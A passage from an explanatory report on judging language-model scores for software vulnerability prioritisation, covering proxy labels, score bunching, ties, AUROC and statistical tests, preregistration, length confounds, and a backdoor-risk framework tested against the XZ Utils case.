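Replay shows whether a crash happens, but an LLM judge, GPT-6 Sol, still had to decide whether the stated cause was right, whether two reports described the same flaw, and how severe each flaw was. Its judgement of the cause had little effect on the totals. Of 58 rejected reports, 12 lacked a required file, 21 had programs that failed to build, 24 produced no verified crash, and only one was rejected because the crash didn't fit the explanation.

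Counting flaws needed more judgement. In a test with 48 reports of ten known flaws, mechanically grouping the reports by crash trace gave 20 groups, twice the true number. The LLM judge recognised all 48 as repeats. But a judge that called everything a repeat would also have passed, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the test included no distinct flaws with similar crashes. Human review of the real results, which reversed 7 of 97 decisions to merge reports, is better evidence.

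To test whether GPT-6 Sol could judge the cause of a crash, Kim and colleagues gave it 30 real crashes paired with wrong explanations, and it rejected the explanation every time. But the researchers wrote those explanations themselves, and an agent's own mistakes could be harder to spot.

On severity, GPT-6 Sol matched the vendor's label in 95.2% of 270 queries about 30 public flaws. Every error across the three judge set-ups underrated the flaw, treating one that gives an attacker more privileges as one that only reveals information. Feng and colleagues found the opposite. One likely reason is that the judge here worked from crash traces and a fixed rubric, and had less persuasive prose to read. An evaluator can't assume that language models always overrate severity.

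Crashes reveal only the flaws that someone triggered. Microsoft fixed 228 vulnerabilities in these components over the following nine months, and the seven models in the main experiment had together found 58 of them. Microsoft's list of fixes was also incomplete, since the agents found 146 distinct defects across all experiments that still crashed a Windows version from the end of that period. An evaluator who treated either the crashes or the fixes as a complete list of flaws would have marked many flawed functions as safe.

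Verified flaws also cluster where they are easy to trigger. Three components that read disk images accounted for 186 of the 248 findings. If those findings were used as labels to evaluate a ranking of kernel functions, a rule that ranked disk-image code first would score well without examining any function for flaws.

### Questions to ask before adopting a proxy

1. What process produced each label, and how far is it from the construct? For the 200 functions, "changed in a security fix" differs from "an outside attacker could exploit this", because fixes also touch harmless code.

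2. Does the model see the evidence that settles the label? Two experts can try 20 items using only the model's input. If they can't answer, the proxy tests something else.

3. What does a missing label mean? A function without a CVE or a crash is usually one that nobody has examined closely. Such a proxy can support statements about the flaws it contains, but precision and false-alarm rates will be unreliable.

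4. What would a perfect judge score, and what would a crude rule score? With 20% label error, the perfect judge gets 80%. If ranking functions by length gets 75%, there is hardly any room left in which to see good judgement.

5. Could the model and the labels make the same mistakes? The risk is highest when a similar model wrote the labels, when the labeller relied on the same report, or when the labels were public before the model's training ended.

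6. How many of the labels are wrong, and in which direction? A hand check of a random sample is worth doing even if it is small. It should include negative labels, which Croft and colleagues had no reliable way to check.

7. If the flaws are planted, did anyone try to hide them from this particular judge?

8. What result would count against the model? The evaluator should decide this before seeing the scores. Somebody who would blame the proxy for a weak correlation has little reason to be impressed by a strong one.

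## Reading the distribution of a model's scores

An evaluator can examine the distribution of a model's scores as soon as the model has run, before finding any proxy. The distribution can show that the scores are too coarse for their intended use, or that the model hardly uses part of the scale. It can't show that the scores are right, since a model could produce the same distribution while giving every urgent function one of the lowest scores.

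### Plotting and counting

1. Plot every score, with a separate bar for each value. Wider bars hide bunching: on a 0–100 scale grouped into tens, fifty scores of 75 look the same as fifty scores spread from 70 to 79.
2. Count the distinct values and the ties.
3. Look for bunching at round numbers and at both ends of the scale.
4. Split the scores into groups that ought to differ, and compare the groups.

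Suppose that a second model scores the 200 functions from 0 to 10, with this result:

| Score | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 50 | 35 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 5 |

The model used six of the eleven possible scores, and the three most common account for 72.5% of the functions. Of the 19,900 pairs of functions, 21% have tied scores. Five functions scored 9 and thirty scored 8, so to fill the reviewer's 20 places, 15 of those thirty have to be chosen by some criterion other than the score.

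Most shapes have an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one.

| Shape | Possible fault | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bunching at round numbers | Habitual answers that depend little on the item | A rough but sound estimate, rounded as a person would round it |
| Pile at the top | Exaggeration | Somebody had already selected the risky items |
| Pile at the bottom | Missed flaws | Flaws are rare, or a formula returns 0 for many items |
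| Pile in the middle | A default answer | The items are alike, or the input lacks the deciding facts |
| Two humps | Sorting by something superficial, such as file type | The collection mixes two kinds of program |
| Smooth, even spread | Random scores | The items really do vary |

For example, the formula Udeshi and colleagues used for software updates gives exactly 0 to any function with no potential impact, so a tall bar at 0 in the histogram is a result of the formula's design.

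Running a second model on the same items helps show whether a cluster of scores comes from the items or from the model. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models graded the same attempted solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used much of the scale, while two Qwen3 models gave most solutions close to 10, so the cluster near 10 came from the Qwen3 models rather than the solutions.

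In the study of bug reports by Feng and colleagues, the ratings from a conventional classifier based on word frequencies clustered in the middle. Its two versions rated 151 and 183 of the 240 reports Medium, although only 94 were, and neither correctly identified any Critical reports. When the language models erred, they tended to rate reports too high.

Models' scores very often bunch at round numbers. In *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), six models answered questions and stated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values, and its three most common values covered 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68.4% of its answers and was right on 79% of those. The models' confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.88, so scores can be useful even when they bunch badly. A 0–20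 scale worked slightly better than 0–100 for every model, but a 0–5 scale lost too much detail.

The scale itself can also shift the scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same 2,284 answers on different scales. From 0 to 5, it gave 78.9% of them the maximum. From 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which it gave to 58.5%. That converts to 80 out of 100, so many answers that had received the maximum now scored lower. Nobody would choose the second scale in practice, but even changing from 0–5 to 0–10 moved 20% of scores by more than ten points out of 100 on a test of following instructions. Some of that may be ordinary variation between runs. Telling the model to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer helped a great deal in mathematics and much less on open-ended questions.

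### Comparing two groups

Suppose that developers have previously patched 50 of the 200 functions for security reasons, and the evaluator expects those functions to score higher on average. Calling scores of 2 and 3 low, 5 medium, and 7 to 9 high gives this table:

| | Low | Medium | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previously patched | 10 | 15 | 25 | 50 |
| Others | 75 | 45 | 30 | 150 |

To get the AUROC by hand, pair every patched function with every other one, which makes 50 × 150 = 7,500 pairs. The patched function scores higher in

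25 × (75 + 45) + 15 × 75 = 4,125 pairs,

and the two tie in

10 × 75 + 15 × 45 + 25 × 30 = 2,175 pairs.

So

AUROC = (4,125 + ½ × 2,175) / 7,500 = 0.695.

Ties make up 29% of the pairs. If a finer scale separated them all in favour of the patched functions, the AUROC would be 0.84; if it separated them all the other way, it would be 0.55.

The Mann-Whitney test estimates how often chance would produce a gap at least this large. It uses the same count, 4,125 + ½ × 2,175 = 5,212.5, called U. If the scores of patched and other functions came from the same distribution, U would average half the pairs, or 3,750, with a standard deviation of about 332 after a correction for ties. The observed value is 4.4 standard deviations higher, and chance would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about once in 100,000 tries. That figure assumes that the functions are independent, which isn't true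 of functions copied from one another.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative shares. Here 20% of patched functions scored low, compared with 50% of the others, and 50% scored medium or below, compared with 80%. The gap is 0.30 both times, for a p-value of about 0.002. (The usual formula assumes no ties, so with only three levels it overstates the p-value.)

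The Mann-Whitney test detects whether one group tends to score higher, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can detect any difference between the two distributions. If half the patched functions had scored low, half high, and all the other functions medium, the AUROC would be exactly 0.5 and the Mann-Whitney test would detect no difference, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap would be 0.50. You can't tell from the size of that gap which group scored higher. Mann-Whitney is therefore the natural choice for testing a prediction that patched functions score higher, and Kolmogorov-Smirnov is useful for noticing an unexpected difference in shape. Neither test can rule out a confounder such as function length.

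A p-value depends on the number of items as well as the size of the difference, so it should be reported with an effect size. With 50,000 items split evenly into two groups, an AUROC of 0.51 would give a p-value of about 0.0001, although a ranking that weak is nearly useless. An AUROC of 0.70 on 20 items, also split evenly, would give about 0.13, even though the difference might be large and real. The AUROC is an effect size and should be reported with a confidence interval. For the 0.695 above, the usual approximation gives about 0.61 to 0.78.

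In *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, a workshop paper from February 2026, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues tested three small, older models on 384 vulnerabilities, half from before the models' training data ended and half from after. They expected better results on the older half, which the models might have read about. Instead, the average F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, was 0.393 on the older half and 0.437 on the newer. The p-value was 0.075, and the effect size, measured by Cohen's d (the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation), was 0.21. For bell-shaped distributions, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.56.

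Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that outdated and conflicting records in the training data hurt the models on older vulnerabilities. The difference is weak evidence for that. It came from 144 combinations of model, prompt and question, which the test treated as independent even though they reused the same vulnerabilities. Four times as many combinations with the same averages and spread would have lowered the p-value to about 0.0004 without making the difference larger.

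### Ties at the cut-off

The AUROC gives half credit for a tie, but a reviewer must either read a function or skip it. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, measured how much ties matter for two established scores, CVSS and EPSS. They imagined a team that can examine 5% of newly published CVEs and decides on each one 30 days after it is published. The team's aim was to choose the CVEs that CISA would add to its KEV catalogue of exploited flaws in the following 180 days.

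For the first quarter of 2026, the team could examine 758 of 15,141 CVEs. Only 169 had a CVSS score above 9.8, which left 589 places for the 1,434 that scored exactly 9.8. So a tie-breaking rule filled more than three-quarters of the list. Let *a* be the number of later-exploited flaws above the tie, *T* the number of tied items, *q* the number of later-exploited flaws among them, and *r* the places left. Then

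fewest caught = a + max(0, r − (T − q))

most caught = a + min(r, q)

average if the team picks at random = a + r × q / T.

With a = 1, T = 1,434, q = 4 and r = 589, these come to 1, 5 and 2.6. Martinuz and Ceravolo broke ties by earliest publication date, and with that rule CVSS caught 4 of the 11 flaws that CISA later listed. It missed one listed flaw in the tie because that CVE was published in March, and the last places went to CVEs published on 11 February. EPSS, which has very few ties, caught 3. Depending on the tie-breaking rule, either score could have come out ahead. Their 2025 data gave a firmer result, because EPSS caught 16 of 40 flaws, while CVSS caught 5 and could have caught at most 9 under any tie-breaking rule.

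The same formulas apply to the patched functions. If the model had reported only low, medium and high, 55 functions would tie at the top for the reviewer's 20 places, and 25 of those are patched. The reviewer's list could contain anywhere from 0 to 20 patched functions, with an average of 9.1 if the reviewer picked at random from the tied functions. Picking at random from all the functions would give 5 on average. An evaluator who reported only the one list the software produced could give a count far above or below the 9.1 average.

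### Upward skew in exploitation forecasts

Empirical Security's *Benchmarking LLMs on the Vulnerability Prioritization Task* is one of the few large tests that compare such a distribution with real outcomes. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 used the public data on 50,000 CVEs to estimate the probability that attackers would exploit each one within 30 days.

The scores were lumpy and skewed upwards. The outcomes showed that all three models often overestimated and often underestimated. An evaluator who had seen only the histograms would probably have concluded that the models overestimate, since attackers exploit only a small fraction of flaws.

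A model's probabilities can be too high overall but too low for the flaws it scores lowest. Suppose that attackers exploit 50 of 1,000 flaws. A model gives 400 flaws a probability of 0.6, and 20 of them are exploited. It gives the other 600 a probability of 0.01, and 30 of them are exploited. The probabilities add up to 246 exploited flaws, about five times the actual number. For the 600 low-scored flaws, they add up to 6, a fifth of the actual number. Dividing every probability by five would make the total almost exactly right but the low probabilities even worse. The ranking would still be no better than chance, because 5% of the flaws in each group are exploited.

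Empirical Security also calculated coverage, which is another name for recall. If a team fixed the 10% of CVEs with the highest scores, it would cover about this share of the exploited ones:

| Source of the ranking | Coverage |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35% |
| EPSS | 80% |

A random choice would cover 10%, so the models' rankings contained some information, though not much. The lumps in the scores also make it hard for a team to fit its list to the time it has, because lowering the threshold slightly adds either no CVEs or a whole block of tied ones.

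These figures warrant some caution. The models are old, and Empirical Security itself calls them "rather cheap". The company helped create EPSS and sells a competing forecast, which it says would cover 95%. It also chose the sample partly by EPSS score and exploitation activity. If that sample has more exploited flaws than a random one would, some of the upward skew was justified.

EPSS does less well at the harder task of predicting which flaws not yet listed as exploited will be listed later. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's study of this task, the top 10% of flaws by EPSS score included 20 of the 40 later listed in the 2025 data and 3 of 11 in early 2026. The study used an older version of EPSS. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced a new version for June 15, 2026, and reports a ranking score of 0.633, compared with 0.514 for its predecessor and about 0.025 for random guessing.

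Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison using the language models of 2026, which may well do better. Ullah and colleagues find in their November 2026 review that language models' advantage over older methods of assessing vulnerabilities varies between evaluation periods, so a good result on one year's CVEs would need to be repeated on the next year's.

### High agreement near the ceiling

When nearly all scores are close to the maximum, two raters will agree closely even if neither can tell good items from bad. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) had four models explain the intent of 240 pieces of text from web requests, 200 of them attacks. An LLM judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, graded the explanations out of 5, and two experts graded 192 of the explanations as a check.

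The judge's total was within one point of the experts' average for 94.3% of the explanations. But the grade had three parts, and kappa between judge and experts was only 0.35 for accuracy, 0.27 for completeness and 0.18 for attention to context. A ceiling effect probably explains the contrast. The experts' average grade was 4.81 and the judge's was 4.72, so there was hardly any room to disagree by more than a point.

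A program that gave every explanation a 5 without reading it would have missed the experts' grades by an average of 5 − 4.81 = 0.19 points, compared with 0.25 for the judge. The program would also have been within one point of the experts' grades at least 80% of the time, but its kappa would have been zero.

When most scores are near the maximum, a low kappa doesn't always mean the judge is poor. On completeness, the two experts were within one point of each other 99.5% of the time, yet their kappa was 0.24, so the judge had no clear expert opinion to match. On accuracy, the experts' kappa was 0.80, so the judge's 0.35 looks like a weakness.

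Sun and colleagues sensibly use the judge's grades only to compare models, but some of the comparisons are unreliable too. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, graded more strictly, with averages between 3.96 and 4.25. Both judges ranked Qwen 3.8 Max first, but DeepSeek's explanations ranked second out of four when DeepSeek was the judge and last when Luna was.

The four models also rated the severity of each request from 1 to 5, a task for which the study had expert labels. The models rated 41% to 60% of requests too high and 3% to 18% too low. These errors were mostly in one direction, unlike those in the exploitation forecasts, but a histogram of the scores alone could not have shown this difference.

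### Getting finer scores

Pairwise comparison replaces "how urgent is this function?" with "which of these two is more urgent?" *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tests both approaches on chatbot answers. GPT-5 used only about 20 values on a 0–100 scale, and its scores tied on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. When asked directly which answer was better, it called a tie on 3.9%. Where the scores tied but the reference labels marked one answer as better, the direct comparison agreed with the labels 78.5% of the time. The model could therefore often tell answers apart even when it had given them the same score. The 7,000 pairs included 500 with one deliberately bad answer, which inflates the overall results more than the result on tied pairs. Pairwise comparison also brought less consistent gains when the task was to choose the best of four answers.

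Comparing all 200 functions with each other takes 19,900 questions instead of 200, and twice as many if the evaluator asks about each pair in both orders. Asking in both orders is useful for close pairs, because *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) finds that models favour an item for its position mostly when the pair is close. A tournament in which each function meets ten others needs only 1,000 questions but loses some precision. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), models asked to choose between two answers still picked a winner when their own scores for the two barely differed, and often picked the other answer when asked again. Comparison also gives only a relative ranking, so one function would come first even if all 200 were harmless.

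Sometimes a model's scores rank the items well and only their position on the scale is off. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) attributes the advantage of pairwise comparison to where the scores fell on the scale, and the advantage disappeared after recalibration. An evaluator with that problem could move the threshold, which takes almost no effort once there are some labels to set it by.

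Structured sub-scores split the judgement into smaller questions, such as whether an attacker needs an account, and a program combines the answers. This removes arithmetic errors like those of two models that Feng and colleagues tested, which chose CVSS ratings that work out to 10.0 but reported 9.8. Splitting the judgement doesn't necessarily improve it. Having GPT-4o assess each rating before scoring raised its accuracy only from 48.75% to 49.58%, well within the margin of error. Sub-scores can still produce ties. CVSS combines eight ratings, yet 3,743 of the 38,368 CVEs in the 2025 data scored exactly 9.8. More sub-scores with more levels would reduce ties, but somebody has to choose and justify the weights.

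Averaging repeated answers is the easiest remedy to set up. Averaging five whole-number scores from 0 to 10 gives results in steps of 0.2 and cuts random variation by a factor of about 2.2. Empirical Security paid $2,400 for one round of scores from three inexpensive models, so five rounds would have cost about $12,000. Averaging can't separate two functions that get a 7 every time, and it doesn't remove consistent bias. When Sun and colleagues ran each request twice, the models gave the same severity rating both times for 71% to 82% of requests, so a second run would have broken only a minority of ties.

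Token probabilities offer finer scores from a single run. A language model produces text in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. An evaluator can weight each possible score by its probability, using the formula in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026):

score = sum of (probability of y × y) over all possible scores y.

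Suppose the model gives one function a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and gives another a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4. The most likely answer is 7 for both, but the weighted scores are 7.4 and 5.8. *TrustJudge* (2025) recommends the weighted score for this reason. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that weighted scores usually did better than single answers, although the best scale to ask for varied with the model and dataset.

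However, the evaluator needs access to the probabilities, and a provider may limit it. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) mentions a commercial service that reveals only the 20 most likely tokens, which is enough for a 0–10 scale but not always for a 0–100 scale. The probabilities can also be poor estimates of how often the model is right. In Landesberg's comparisons, their average error was 0.27, compared with 0.12 for probabilities the model gave when asked. When a model reasons at length before answering, its reasoning often determines the score before the model writes it. Nearly all the probability then falls on one token, and the weighted score is hardly finer than the answer itself.

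## Turning expert observations into predictions that can fail

The comparison of patched functions with the others assumed that the patched ones should score higher. Expectations like this usually come from professional code reviewers. In a hypothesis-driven check, an evaluator turns an expert's observation into a prediction about the scores, commits to it before scoring, and then tests whether the scores match it. The check needs no labels, but it is of little use if a poor judge would pass it as easily as a good one.

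### From observation to prediction

Here is one observation about the 200 functions taken through every step.

1. Ask practitioners what they have noticed, one at a time and before anyone has seen a score. A reviewer says that functions which needed a security fix once often need another.
2. Record what the observation rests on and where it doesn't hold. The reviewer has seen this in about a dozen audits and thinks that such functions handle awkward input. The reviewer would not expect it of functions that developers have since rewritten from scratch, or changed only while replacing an unsafe call throughout the program. (Suppose that none of the 50 patched functions is of either kind.)
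3. Turn the observation into a prediction with a direction. The model will score the 50 patched functions higher than the 150 others. "Scores will be related to patch history" won't do, because a model that scored patched functions lower would satisfy it too.
4. Name the rival explanation. Patched functions tend to be long, and the model may simply give long functions high scores.
5. Choose a comparison that separates the two explanations, and the smallest effect that would matter. The evaluator will compare patched functions only with others of similar length, and will count an AUROC of at least 0.60 as a pass.
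6. Write all of this down, with the exact prompt and model version, before the model scores anything.

The reviewer has to state the exceptions before the scores are known. If the reviewer first mentioned rewritten functions after several of them had scored low, nobody could tell whether the exception came from expertise or was invented to explain the low scores.

Interviews are useful because experts often haven't written down their criteria. For *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) interviewed 15 practitioners from eight organisations about what makes a good report on a security alert. Most of the organisations had no formal criteria, although several veterans applied similar ones. The interviews produced 337 comments, and no new themes appeared after the fourteenth interview. Three other practitioners reviewed the resulting checklist, and the researchers kept the items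 that at least two reviewers found useful. One practitioner and one researcher then applied the checklist separately to ten real reports. They sometimes applied the same criterion differently, agreeing on whether the report met an item for just over 60% of the items.

Okada and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 suggest checklist items. Predictions used to test a language model should not come from a language model, since a model is likely to pass predictions that reflect its own tendencies.

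### Fixing the prediction before scoring

Scientists register a study by depositing its hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect data. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) explain in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that this gives weaker protection with language models. The model is available at any time, so a researcher can try prompts until one gives the desired result and only then register that prompt.

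They propose registering the whole experiment and running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. The registration has to state which models qualify, how to calculate the result from valid answers, and what to do with invalid ones. Between August 2025 and May 2026, the average wait for a new model would have been 14.5 days.

The test of this idea used 11 set-ups on 20 models in two tasks where the true effect was zero. In one task, a model had to pick which of two consecutive food diaries contained fewer calories. A set-up counted as giving a false result if the model picked the later day at least 53% of the time, and in 32 of 44 such cases (73%) the next model did not repeat it. But with 100 pairs of diaries, a model guessing at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so chance alone would produce a failure to repeat in 69% of cases, close to the 73% observed. The argument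 for waiting for the next model doesn't depend on that figure, because nobody can tune a prompt to a model that doesn't exist yet.

An evaluator who can't wait can develop the prompt on one program and register predictions for another that the model hasn't scored.

Two recent studies show what registration can look like. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked the predictions, pass criteria, prompts and marking scripts for each experiment in one file, and did not edit the file if a flaw turned up later. Its software also stopped if the provider returned a different model version. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) stored each file with a timestamp and a SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. These records were local, as the paper acknowledges,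 so an outsider has to trust the date unless the team publishes the hash or uses an independent registry.

Researchers can change their plans without invalidating the test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), the team registered its forecasts on March 6, revised them on April 20 and first looked at the outcomes on April 21. It later found and disclosed an error in the registered estimates for a rival method. Correcting the error made that method look better.

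### A shortcut that looks like expertise

Suppose that 40 of the 50 patched functions are long, and 40 of the 150 others are. A scorer that looks only at length gives every long function the same high score and every short one the same low score. Its AUROC for patched against other functions is

(40 × 110 + ½ × (40 × 40 + 10 × 110)) / 7,500 ≈ 0.77.

Among the long functions all the scores tie, so the AUROC is 0.50, and the same goes for the short ones. The scorer knows nothing about security, yet it beats the 0.695 of the model whose scores the evaluator grouped into low, medium and high. Those scores could divide between long and short functions in very different ways:

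| Functions (low / medium / high scores) | If the model follows length | If it also detects something else |
|---|---|---|
| 40 long, patched | 4 / 12 / 24 | 7 / 12 / 21 |
| 40 long, others | 4 / 12 / 24 | 18 / 12 / 10 |
| 10 short, patched | 6 / 3 / 1 | 3 / 3 / 4 |
| 110 short, others | 71 / 33 / 6 | 57 / 33 / 20 |
| AUROC, all pairs | 0.695 | 0.695 |
| AUROC, pairs in the same length group | 0.51 | 0.66 |

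Only the right-hand version passes at 0.60. The standard error of the matched AUROC is about 0.05, so a model that judges only by length would reach 0.60 by chance about once in 40 tries.

Length is a strong shortcut in real data too. Bian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating fix reversal*, divided the labelled functions in a dataset called PrimeVul into five groups by length. In the training data, 0.27% of the shortest functions were vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest. Ranking functions by length alone gave an AUROC comparable to that of CodeBERT, a small code model that the researchers had trained to find vulnerabilities. (Inserting harmless comments was often enough to raise its scores.)

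Two length groups are rather coarse, since the patched functions may still be the longer ones within the "long" group. Bian and colleagues compare each vulnerable function only with safe ones within about 5% of its length, then average the results over the five groups. An evaluator with 200 functions may not find many matches that close, and would have to accept a looser limit or use more code.

Matching also removes some legitimate information, because long functions do contain more flaws. The matched AUROC shows whether the model adds information beyond line count, but the overall AUROC better measures how useful the ranking is.

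An evaluator can't safely assume whether a model will do better on longer or shorter functions. *SoK* (2025) reports that language models detected vulnerabilities better in longer functions, and suggests that the extra context helped. Bian and colleagues cite another benchmark, SecVulEval, where models did better on shorter ones. A model that tends to flag long functions whether or not they are flawed would also catch more of the flaws in them, so an evaluator needs to measure false alarms at each length to tell whether the model is recognizing flaws or just reacting to length.

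Dividing by size doesn't solve the problem. One example is infrastructure code, which describes the servers, networks and storage that a cloud provider should set up. Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ran three automatic scanners on 1,196 files written by 12 language-model set-ups and 634 files written by people, and measured the number of findings per declared resource, such as a server or storage bucket. In the human files, this density fell from 4.51 for files with a single resource to 1.10 for files with 20 or more. Across the generated files, the rank correlation between size and density was −0.55.

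If files are not matched by size, the conclusion depends on the task. Claude Opus 4.6, when told to reason step by step, averaged 1.90 findings per resource on complex tasks and 11.97 on simple ones, compared with 2.66 for human files. It would therefore look safer than people on complex tasks and more than four times worse on simple ones. But the files also differed in size. Generated files declared about 50 resources on average for complex tasks and about 3 for simple ones, while human files declared about 5. Among files with one resource, generated files had 4.9 times as many findings per resource as human files. Among files with 20 or more, they had 1.4 times as many, a difference that could be chance.

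Some of the trend may come from missed resources. If the software misses some of a file's resources, it underestimates the file's size and so overestimates its density, and Shaw warns that this happened in two of the four formats. Over half the prompts also asked for an insecure setting, but after Shaw removed those prompts, every set-up still had at least 2.4 times the human density.

### How much a passed prediction is worth

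The value of a pass depends on how often a poor judge would also pass:

evidence ratio = chance that a sound judge passes / chance that a shortcut passes.

Suppose a model with sound judgement passes a check 90% of the time. If a model using a shortcut passes 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio for a pass is 1.5. If the shortcut passes only 10% of the time, the ratio is 9. An evaluator who started out thinking the two explanations equally likely should be 60% confident that the model's judgement is sound after it passes the first check, or 90% confident after it passes the second.

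Failing an easy check is more informative than passing it. On the weak check, the chance of failing is 10% if the hypothesis is true and 40% if it is false, so a failure cuts the evaluator's confidence from 50% to 20%, while a pass raises it only to 60%.

Ratios can be multiplied only when the checks could fail separately. Suppose the experts also expect high scores for functions that face the internet, parse files, handle passwords or have many authors. Together with the prediction about patched functions, that makes five predictions. If they could fail separately, five passes with a ratio of 1.5 each would give 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6. But if all five groups consist mainly of long functions, a judge that scores by length will pass all five checks or none. The five passes then have a combined ratio of 1.5, much less than the ratio of 9 from one pass on a length-matched check.

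Before scoring, the evaluator can measure the shortcut's pass rate by running a line-counting program through every planned check, on several collections of code if possible, and then redesign the checks the program passes. The sound judge's rate is harder to estimate because nobody has a judge known to be sound, though experienced reviewers could try a small sample.

Missing scores can distort the ratio. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes this problem in automated attack testing, where software often records an attempt it can't evaluate as a failed attack. Suppose the software recognises 90% of real successes and reports 10% of failures as successes, a ratio of 9. If it can't evaluate 40% of the successes and 10% of the failures, the observed rates are 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% and 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%, and the ratio drops to 6. Similarly, a model might refuse to score a function that looks like an attack.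 Recording the refusal as 0 would put some of the most urgent functions at the bottom of the ranking, so the registration should state how to treat refusals.

### A framework for backdoor risk

Nobody has a list of the open-source packages that contain undiscovered backdoors. In *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks*, Yan, Luo and colleagues (2026) started from the steps an attacker would take and chose 16 metrics, in four groups, to score packages for that risk.

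| Main attack stage | Group of metrics | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Dependency impact | 0.3 | Important packages depend on it |
| Join the project and gain trust | Community quality | 0.3 | New contributors gain merge rights easily |
| Hide the malicious code | Payload concealment | 0.2 | Test folders contain binary files |
| Run it on other systems | Continuous integration | 0.2 | Automated workflows use untrusted components |

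They began with 319 packages that the Linux distribution Debian labels required, important or standard, and scored the 66 that had valid public repositories on GitHub. Ordinary software calculated ten of the metrics. GPT-4o helped with the other six by inferring each binary file's purpose from file paths and judging whether proposed changes matched their descriptions.

The risk levels varied a lot between groups. In continuous integration, 39.4% of packages were high risk, compared with 13.6% in payload concealment and 1.5% (a single package) in community quality. Over 80% of packages were medium risk in community quality, and over 78% were low risk in dependency impact. These figures show that the framework gives packages different risk levels, but not that the packages it rates highest are the riskiest.

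For that, Yan and colleagues looked at the repository of XZ Utils, the backdoored compression package. They report these scores, where 1 is the highest:

| Metric | XZ | Packages rated high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Important packages depend on it | 1.0 | 12% |
| Essential packages depend on it | 1.0 | 6% |
| Binary files among the tests | 1.0 | 35% |
| Number of binary files | 0.88 | 20% |
| Automatic dependency alerts disabled | 1.0 | 62% |
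| Untrusted workflow components | 0.78 | 39% |
| Merge rights easy to gain | 0.64 | 53% |
| Weak review of changes | 0.58 | 0% |
| Community popularity | 0.21 | 6% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the XZ attack "aligns closely" with their model, but their table supports this less well than it seems to. The scores that stand out most are for dependency impact, which measures how much damage a backdoor could do, not how likely one is. The attacker got in by earning the maintainers' trust, and the scores for that route are middling. The workflow metrics match only loosely, because the backdoor became active when Linux distributions built the package from its release archive, not in GitHub's workflows. Yan and colleagues also don't give XZ an overall score or rank it among the other packages.

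A prediction should state in advance whether a high or low score would support it, because otherwise almost any score could be made to fit. XZ's popularity score of 0.21 is an example. Yan and colleagues say that higher values always mean more risk and that unpopular projects are easier to infiltrate, so 0.21 should mean that XZ was popular and fairly safe in this respect. But their formula for stars and followers gives popular projects higher values, which would make 0.21 a sign of risk.

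XZ was also already famous when they built the framework. They say the attack directly inspired the community metrics, and they gave dependency impact and community quality extra weight partly because both had mattered in it. Even a poor framework built this way would probably flag XZ. If a poor framework did so 90% of the time and a sound one 99% of the time, a pass would have an evidence ratio of 1.1. The check was still worth running, because a framework that missed the case it was modelled on would have a serious fault.

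A stronger test would freeze the metrics and weights, apply them to attacks not used to design them, and compare each targeted package with similar packages as they stood before the attack. *SourceBroken* (2025) comes closer to this with a different score, SourceRank, which rates open-source packages. The researchers tested SourceRank on many known malicious packages from PyPI, the main collection of Python packages, and found that it did not reliably distinguish them from harmless ones.

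XZ also provides little evidence about GPT-4o's judgement, because the parts of the score that used the language model carry at most about 17% of the total weight. Most of the calculation therefore stayed the same when Yan and colleagues substituted three other models, which helps to explain why the ranking hardly changed (rank correlations above 0.98).

### Ranking functions in Windows

In *Needles at Scale*, Bommarito (2026) faced the problem of the 200 functions on a far larger scale. The task was to decide which of 7.2 million Windows functions a researcher or AI agent should read first. An inexpensive language model labelled the 5.55 million with public names. It received each function's name and a summary of features, such as which functions it calls and whether it copies memory, but not its code. Bommarito says that nobody can calculate a true-positive rate at this scale.

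The paper relies instead on what an experienced researcher would expect. Severe labels should be rare, and the model marked 0.18% of functions as critical and 1.83% as reachable from a remote machine. Routine start-up code should rank low, and manual spot checks found that it did. Combining the labels with simple filters left about 22,000 candidates.

A poor judge would produce much of this too. A program that marked 0.18% of functions critical at random would be just as selective. A fixed rule rather than the model gave the lowest labels to functions that matched known patterns of routine code, so part of the spot check was bound to succeed.

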